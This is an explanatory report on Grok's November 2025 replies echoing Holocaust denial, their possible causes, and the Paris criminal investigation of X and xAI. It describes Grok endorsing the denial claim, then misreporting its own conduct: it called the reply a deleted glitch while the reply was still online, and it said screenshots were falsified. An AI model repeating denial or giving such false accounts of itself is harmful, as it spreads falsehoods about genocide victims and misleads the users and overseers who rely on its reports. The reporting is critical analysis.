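The Auschwitz Memorial responded to Grok publicly on 19 November. It posted a screenshot of Grok's reply and noted that "denying the Holocaust violates the regulations of X". It cited SS documents, testimony and photographs taken by the camp resistance, and explained that the ventilation cleared the gas after the killings. It called denial of the gas chambers "a disgraceful assault on the memory" of the victims and an insult to the prisoners who had risked their lives to document the crimes.

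Much of this wording came from the *Stop denial* page. The museum had launched the campaign less than four months earlier, and it already listed the denialist claim that Zyklon B was only for disinfection. The Auschwitz Memorial's announcement, *Stop Denial* (2025), advises people to reply to denial with a link to the evidence even if they can't convince the denier, because others will read the exchange, which is also a good reason to reply to a chatbot.

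The press coverage quotes no statement from Yad Vashem or the Mémorial de la Shoah, the Holocaust museum and archive in Paris, about Grok's French replies.

When the Memorial challenged it, Grok reversed itself, calling the reality of the Holocaust "indisputable" and writing, "I reject denialism outright". The Jewish Chronicle described this as an apology, but the words it quotes include no apology or mention of the earlier reply. Grok also listed "Zyklon B residues in gas chamber ruins" as evidence for the genocide, though two days earlier it had used the same residues as evidence against the gassings.

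Grok had already given a different account in German on 18 November, in answer to a separate question. It called the statement about the crematoria "false" and attributed it to "an anomalous glitch in an early output". It wrote that the error came from unfiltered training data and "was immediately deleted and corrected", Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien reported. But the French reply was still online the following evening.

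In at least one other post, Grok denied making the claim and alleged that someone had "falsified" the screenshots to attribute absurd statements to it, according to The Guardian. Within a few days, Grok had endorsed the claim, retracted it and accused others of inventing it. As with its explanations in May, none of these answers is good evidence of what went wrong.

### Possible causes

The thread is an obvious possible cause. The question presupposed the disinfection claim, the post above it came from a denier, and xAI had found in July that Grok gave too much weight to matching earlier posts. Grok's later answers fit this pattern, since it denied the gas chambers to a Hitler admirer and affirmed them to the Auschwitz Memorial. But xAI could also have changed something between those answers. Adamson reported on 21 November that Grok's answers about Auschwitz now appeared accurate.

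The hostile thread can't fully explain Grok's replies, because a public chatbot has to handle leading questions, and other chatbots usually do. Grok had also got into trouble in France the week before for spreading false far-right stories about the 2015 attack on the Bataclan concert hall in Paris and making up witnesses to support them. Two such failures so close together suggest that the problem went beyond one conversation.

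The training data, or a web search, probably supplied the argument. Grok reproduced the denial case in some detail, down to the contrast between decontamination and "repeated homicidal gassings". Nathalie Tehio, president of the French Human Rights League (LDH), said that the reply raised the question of what material xAI trains its AI on. A Cornell University study cited by Engadget found 42 citations of the neo-Nazi site Stormfront in Grokipedia, Musk's online encyclopedia. The researchers called this a trivial share of all its sources, and the finding doesn't show that the reply bot used such sites. Other companies' training data presumably includes denial literature too, and a model needs some knowledge of the claims to refute them, so exposure to such material doesn't explain why Grok endorsed the argument.

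LDH and the anti-racism group SOS Racisme blamed X, arguing in *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* that the network's algorithms favour hateful content and that, with so little moderation, replies like these were predictable. This is plausible because Grok can search X for its answers, but the groups offered no technical evidence for it.

xAI's instructions are another possible cause, and the July episode is the main reason to suspect them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that the system prompt xAI introduced early that month told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Its line about "politically incorrect" claims covered only well-substantiated ones.

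Within days Grok was praising Hitler. After a fake account named "Cindy Steinberg" posted an anti-white message, Grok commented "every damn time" on the surname and explained that the phrase referred to Ashkenazi Jewish surnames. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with anti-white hate, it answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." xAI deleted posts, apologised for the bot's "horrific behavior" and said that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Whatever steps xAI took did not prevent the French reply in November, and the round-the-clock monitoring team it had promised in May did not get that reply taken down quickly.

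Nobody outside xAI can say whether Grok had similar instructions in November. The press reports do not identify the prompt or the model version behind the French replies. xAI's published prompt for that date wouldn't settle the question either, given the mismatch that Willison found in July. A new model version could also have changed Grok's behaviour under the same prompt. Repeated runs could separate these causes, as with the May reply, but they would have to vary the model version and the search results as well as the prompt.

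xAI offered no explanation in the days after the replies spread. X did not answer The Guardian's request for comment, and by 21 November neither company had replied to the Associated Press. In May xAI had at least published a statement about the altered prompt, though it didn't mention the Holocaust. In November the only explanation on offer was Grok's story about a glitch.

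## The Paris criminal investigation of X

Criminal investigators in Paris are examining how Grok works, which could still reveal why it gave the French replies. Their investigation began ten months before the replies as an inquiry into X's recommendation algorithm, and now covers nine suspected offences, including Holocaust denial.

### What French law forbids

France's law against Holocaust denial dates from 1990. Yadan (2026), in *Proposition de loi (n° 575) visant à lutter contre les formes renouvelées*, recounts that when the National Assembly began debating the bill that May, François Asensi, the deputy who presented it, cited 18 antisemitic acts and 149 threats in the previous year. The law, known as the Gayssot Act after the Communist deputy Jean-Claude Gayssot, added article 24 bis to the press law of 1881.

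Article 24 bis makes it a crime to publicly contest the existence of crimes against humanity as the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal defined them. It applies if the perpetrators belonged to an organisation that the tribunal declared criminal, or if a court has convicted them. The SS was such an organisation, so the article covers denial of the murders in the Auschwitz gas chambers. It also covers statements made online. The version that the Conseil constitutionnel (2016) quoted when it upheld the article sets a maximum penalty of one year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

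The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court of appeal, overturned an acquittal and ruled that judges must decide what a disputed statement means, looking beyond its words if necessary. In Grok's case, judges could consider the Holocaust denier's post at the top of the thread. French courts also treat denial as punishable when it is presented as doubt or insinuation. That would matter more for Grok's English reply of May 2025, which only professed skepticism, but prosecutors have not mentioned that reply in their statements on the case.

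The meaning of the French reply is hardly in dispute. It is much harder to say who, in law, made the statement.

### Who could be liable for a chatbot's post

Criminal liability for Grok's answer could fall on the companies behind Grok and X, and on the people who run them. A court can't convict Grok itself, because it is not a legal person. The user who asked the leading question is responsible for his own post, but he did not write the answer.

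The companies seem largely exempt from criminal liability for Holocaust denial. Article 43-1 of the press law excludes company liability wherever the law's own rules on responsibility apply. Those rules treat the publishing director, an individual, as the main offender, or the author if there is no director. A 1982 law sets out similar rules for online services. *Projet de loi de cohésion républicaine* (Sénat, 2026), a government bill of July 2026, confirms the gap, since the government writes in its explanatory notes that the bill "introduces" company liability for hate-related press offences, which include denial.

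The bill would change the law in other ways that bear on a case like this one:

- It would replace "contested" in article 24 bis with wording that covers denying crimes against humanity or grossly minimising or trivialising them. This would bring the offence closer to what IHRA calls distortion.
- Police could order a host to remove content that is manifestly denialist and likely to cause serious public disorder. A host that failed to do so within 24 hours would commit an offence, and a company could face a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

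The Senate is due to debate the bill on 14 December 2026, according to Public Sénat's *Le projet de loi de lutte contre le racisme et l’antisémitisme* (2026). Even if parliament passes it, prosecutors could not use it against the November 2025 replies, because France does not apply harsher criminal laws retroactively.

Liability also depends on whether X is a publisher or a host. A publisher is liable for what it publishes, while a host, which stores material supplied by others, is liable only if it knows that something is illegal and fails to remove it promptly. Social networks normally rely on host status for their users' posts. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) describes this protection as a long-standing principle of French and European law that applies as long as the host plays no active part in selecting or approving content.

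The lawyer Etienne Wery thinks this protection is weakening. In *Le point sur … la responsabilité de l'hébergeur* (2026), he writes that courts are taking a harder line on platforms that claim to be hosts. In *Les réseaux sociaux peuvent-ils encore prétendre être des « hébergeurs » ?* (2026), he asks whether networks whose business is holding users' attention can still count as hosts.

That debate is mainly about posts that users write, and Grok's replies fit the idea of hosting even less well. xAI's model generated the text about disinfection, and xAI's own account posted it. The best defence for X Corp, the company that runs the network, might be that xAI is a separate company and X merely hosted its post. A court could find this artificial, because Musk controls both companies and X offers Grok as part of its service.

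Even if X counted as a host, that status might not protect it, because the main reply stayed online for days. The defence would depend on when someone responsible at X learned of the reply and what that person did about it.

Intent is probably the hardest element to prove. French law requires it for an offence of this kind, so carelessness in building or testing a chatbot would not be enough. Prosecutors would have a strong case if they found an instruction for Grok to question the gas chambers, or messages showing that managers knew of the reply and chose to leave it up. If the model only echoed a denier's thread, it is difficult to see whose intent they could prove.

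After the "MechaHitler" episode of July 2025, xAI could hardly claim it did not know that Grok might repeat hate speech. But knowing that a product is unreliable is different from wanting it to deny the Holocaust, and xAI could point to its apology for the episode.

### From X's algorithm to Grok's replies

The case began with two reports that the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received on 12 January 2025, alleging that someone was using X's algorithm for foreign interference (Parquet de Paris, 2025). One came from Éric Bothorel, a deputy in President Emmanuel Macron's party. According to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026), he complained of a narrower range of views on X, unclear reasons for changes to the algorithm, and Musk's personal interventions. The other came from a director of cybersecurity in the public administration,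 who claimed that a major change to the algorithm had led to a surge of hateful content.

Paris prosecutors later wrote that they had opened the investigation in January 2025, though many accounts date it to July. They handed it to the national gendarmerie, one of France's two police forces, on 9 July and announced it on 11 July. They named two suspected offences, neither related to the Holocaust: tampering with an automated data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as an organised group.

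Paris prosecutors added Grok's replies to their investigation of X on 19 November 2025, after three government ministers had reported them. Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the prosecutor's office described the replies to AFP as "Holocaust-denying comments" and said that "the functioning of the AI will be analysed". This analysis matters because only technical evidence can show why Grok produced the replies, whose text was already public.

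The next day LDH and SOS Racisme announced a joint complaint for contesting crimes against humanity. They were also reporting the reply to Pharos, the police platform for illegal online content, and to Arcom, the regulator that checks whether platforms meet their moderation duties. The regulatory route is in some ways simpler than a prosecution, because a regulator can assess whether a company's safeguards were adequate without having to prove that anyone intended a particular post.

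The European Commission, though, is the main regulator of the largest platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. It called Grok's post "repugnant" but did not confirm that it would take further measures, according to heise online's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok*. The Commission did take two actions that were not about Holocaust denial. It opened an investigation in January 2026 after Grok produced sexual deepfakes. It had also fined X €120 million over shortcomings that included misleading blue checkmarks, according to *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (Corbet, 2026).

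### The search, the summonses and the judges

On 3 February 2026 the gendarmerie's cyber unit searched X's Paris offices, with officers from the EU police agency Europol present. The Paris prosecutor's office said it had widened the case after reports that Grok was spreading Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes (Parquet de Paris, 2026). It listed seven suspected offences, including contesting crimes against humanity, and left X the same day. *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (LDH, 2026) welcomed the search, described X as a far-right platform and urged politicians and the media to leave it.

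Prosecutors also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April as the network's de facto and legal managers at the time of the events. The interviews were to let them give their side and describe any compliance measures they planned. Prosecutors summoned X employees as witnesses for the same week.

Two days before the interviews, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Justice Department had declined, in a two-page letter, to assist the French investigation. The department called the French requests "an effort to entangle the United States in a politically charged criminal proceeding", according to Petrequin (2026), in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*. It also argued that France was trying to regulate a public forum in a way contrary to the free-speech protections of the US First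 Amendment.

Sultan and Hummel (2026) report in *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* that the prosecutors replied that they had no knowledge of any such letter and that the French constitution guaranteed judicial independence. If the American refusal stands, it could weaken the Holocaust denial count in particular. xAI is an American company, and the records that would show what instructions Grok had and who knew about the reply are probably in the United States. The search in Paris may have found much less on either question.

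Neither Musk nor Yaccarino appeared on 20 April. Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026) reports that prosecutors told AFP they had "taken note" of the absences. Prosecutors had already said that a failure to appear would not stop the investigation.

On 7 May the Parquet de Paris (2026) announced that it had opened a judicial investigation the day before. In such an investigation, investigating judges take over the case from prosecutors, gather evidence for and against the suspects, and decide whether to send anyone to trial. The prosecutors listed nine suspected offences. Most concern personal data, interference with data-processing systems, child sexual abuse images and sexual deepfakes. The last is "Contestation de crime contre l'humanité, facilitée par l'intelligence artificielle Grok", or contesting crimes against humanity, facilitated by the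 artificial intelligence Grok.

The word "facilitated" doesn't specify the main offender. Prosecutors used "complicity" for the child abuse images but not for this count, although some news reports, including Davies's *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*, describe it as complicity in denial. Treating Grok as a tool avoids the problem that software can't commit a crime, but the judges still have to identify the person who used it to deny the Holocaust.

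Prosecutors asked the judges to place five parties under formal investigation: Musk, Yaccarino and the companies X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and X AI. A suspect gets this status if judges find serious or consistent evidence against them. English-language reports sometimes call this being charged, but it is not a conviction and does not always lead to a trial. The judges would first summon the suspects. If they did not appear, the judges could issue a warrant with the same legal effect, as Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains.

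The prosecutors did not specify which counts they want to bring against whom. Yaccarino is an unlikely suspect for the denial count, because she had left X four months before Grok posted the French replies. The companies may have been named for the other offences, given the limits of the press law. That makes Musk the most obvious suspect for the denial count, but the prosecutors have published no evidence that he knew of the replies while they were online.

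### X's defence and the prosecutors' aim

In July 2025 X's Global Government Affairs account called the investigation "politically motivated" and accused prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech. It called Bothorel's accusation of foreign interference "completely false". It said the authorities had asked for X's recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts, and it questioned the motives of the researchers who it said would examine them. X refused to comply. After the search in February, X called the raid "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and said that it "categorically denies any wrongdoing". Musk called the search a "political attack". When the American refusal became public, he posted, "Indeed, this needs to stop."

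This complaint has some merit, especially for the early part of the case. A politician from the president's party started it with an accusation about political influence, which is much harder to define than a false statement about Auschwitz. Real-time access to every post would be a very broad demand, if X described it accurately. LDH, one of the complainants, openly campaigns against X. French prosecutors answer to the justice minister, although the law has barred the minister since 2013 from giving them instructions in individual cases. Investigating judges don't answer to the minister, so the handover to them in May partly addresses the objection.

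X's complaint is weaker against the Holocaust denial count. X made its main argument in July 2025, four months before Grok's French replies, so the argument could not have addressed them. Its later denials were general and did not specifically defend what Grok posted. As Hendrix points out, much of the evidence behind the allegations is public, which makes it hard to defend calling them "baseless". The political views of the people who reported the posts also do not affect whether the posts broke the law.

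The free-speech argument reflects a difference between US and French law. The First Amendment generally protects Holocaust denial from punishment, while France has prosecuted it for more than three decades. In 2003 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from the French writer Roger Garaudy, whom French courts had convicted under article 24 bis. The French law applies to a company doing business in France. Grok also made a free-speech argument when a user challenged it over the gas chambers, citing the US Constitution and writing that the label "denialism" stifles debate, according to Worldcrunch.

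In February the Paris prosecutor's office described its approach as "constructive" and said it aimed to make sure that X follows French law, "insofar as it operates within the national territory". In May it repeated that aim and added that it wanted to protect victims of crime online and offline. But by then it was also asking for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, so its approach had become more confrontational after the missed interviews.

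### The case since May 2026

According to press reports in August, French magistrates were considering treating X as a co-author of offences in its users' posts, which could in theory lead to heavier penalties or even a block on X in France. Godard described the story as unconfirmed, and it appeared on a site for iPhone users, so it deserves little weight until a court or prosecutor confirms it.

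Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the Paris cybercrime section, then made the case against Musk in public. Her book *Cybercombattante*, due out on 2 September, calls for him to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026). Brousse also led the investigation behind the 2024 arrest of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram. She writes that she has "far more to lose than to gain" from taking on such cases.

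The book did not change Musk's legal position, because Brousse's office had already made the same request in May and only the judges can grant it. The book may have helped Musk's side a little, since they can more easily call the case a personal campaign when a prosecutor argues for the request in print while judges are still considering it.

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public report that the judges have placed Musk, Yaccarino or any of the three companies under formal investigation. Judicial investigations in France are confidential, so the judges could have taken unreported steps, though a decision against Musk would be hard to keep secret for long. No court has yet ruled on whether Grok's replies were a crime or who would be responsible if they were.
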